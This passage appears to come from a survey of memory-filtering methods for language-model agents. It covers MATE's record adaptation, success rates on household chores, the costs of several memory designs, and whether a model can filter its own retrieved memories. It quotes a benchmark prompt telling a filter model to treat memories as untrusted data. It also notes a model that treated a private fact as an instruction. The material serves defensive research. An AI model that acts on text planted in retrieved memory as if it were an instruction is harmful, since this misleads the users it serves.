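*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MATE, software that changes records after retrieval. MATE removes old instructions, extracts each action with the situation before and after it, and translates outdated commands using a fixed table. It then trims the result to a set length. For travel planning, it keeps general constraints instead of individual actions.

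The main test used 134 simulated household chores. Every stored record was a success, but some commands had changed since.

| What the agent received | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Original records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Original records with commands translated | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Records adapted by MATE | 81.3% | 93.3% |

Translating the commands produced most of the improvement, although it changed only 19 of 877 lines. The problem was therefore mainly expired experience, like the renamed calendar field in the study by Xu and colleagues. The gain over having no records was statistically significant only for the larger model.

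Adaptation can also remove useful information. When the records were fresh, the smaller model completed 79.9% of chores with the full records and 76.9% with the adapted ones. In travel planning, the larger model produced acceptable plans in up to 11.3% of cases with full records, but in only 6.4% with adapted ones. MATE also doesn't check whether a record is relevant, so it would adapt the record of the database repair and pass it on to the grant review.

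### Costs and tests on unrelated tasks

| Design | Added cost | Unrelated material in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | $0.13 to $2.21 to sort 500 lists of memories once | Yes, facts about the user |
| Workflow groups (Qiu and colleagues) | About $1 per 1,000 records, and 300 more tokens per task than plain search | Partly: a mixed store, but full records only from the same environment |
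| Trained gate (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.02 to 0.12 seconds per search | Yes, facts about the user |
| Tags and contrast links (Zhu and colleagues) | 6 seconds per task and about twice the input of an agent with no memory | No, each store came from one benchmark |
| Lessons on diagnosis (Ji and colleagues) | 54% more tokens than the unaided agent | No, new tasks came from the same benchmark |
| Adapted records (Li and colleagues) | No model calls, but someone must write the translation table | No |

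None of these tests varied only the outcome of an earlier task. Running the previous section's experiment with and without each filter could fill this gap. A good filter would reduce the effect of the repair's success or failure on the grant review, while preserving the effect of a related outcome.

### Can a language model filter its own memories?

Many filters rely on a language model's judgement. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, uses one model call to re-rank the retrieved records, then gives the agent the top-ranked one. *PATH-Bench*, by Yang and colleagues, includes a prompt for a model that decides how to handle each retrieved memory before it enters the agent's context. Under this prompt, the model must treat the memory as untrusted data and must not attempt the task itself.

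A model that can't ignore a failed repair while scoring a proposal may still be able to judge whether the repair is relevant, because a model can identify something as irrelevant and still be affected by it. When Rodionov and colleagues put a passage of Shakespeare before a mathematics problem, the model dismissed the passage and then checked its work less than usual. That model might still make a good filter, since a separate call could remove the passage before the model started on the problem.

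The objection is stronger when the model misjudges what is relevant. Dabas and colleagues found signs that a model treated a fact about the user's private life as an instruction. A filter based on the same model might let that fact through for the same reason.

How much a filter's mistakes matter depends on whether the agent makes mistakes on the same records. Suppose the filter passes 20% of irrelevant records, and 20% of irrelevant records would sway the agent if it saw them. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, 4% of irrelevant records get through and sway the agent. If they always coincide, 20% do, the same as with no filter.

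Human checks provide some evidence of accuracy. In Sentry, the same model acted as the agent, diagnosed its failures and judged its recoveries. People agreed with 86.0% of its decisions about whether to step in and 81.8% of its judgements about recovery. In LifeMem, people found that 91% of the sampled records fitted their group's main workflow. But these figures don't show whether the remaining mistakes occur in the same cases as the agent's own.

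MemGate makes no model calls while the agent works, but the objection still applies because GPT-4o mini both wrote its training examples and graded the answers for irrelevant influence. Any influence that GPT-4o mini doesn't recognise would be missing from both the training examples and the score, so the true rate may be higher than 3.5%. Fixed rules, such as a list of opposite operations or a table of commands, avoid this problem but cover only the cases someone thought to include.

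A filter could also react to the outcome, for example by admitting more records marked "failed" because warnings seem important. Developers can test for this by changing only that word and counting how often the filter's decision changes. They could also hide the outcome from the filter. The repair's relevance to the review usually depends on what the two tasks share, such as a faulty command line, and the filter can check for that without the outcome.
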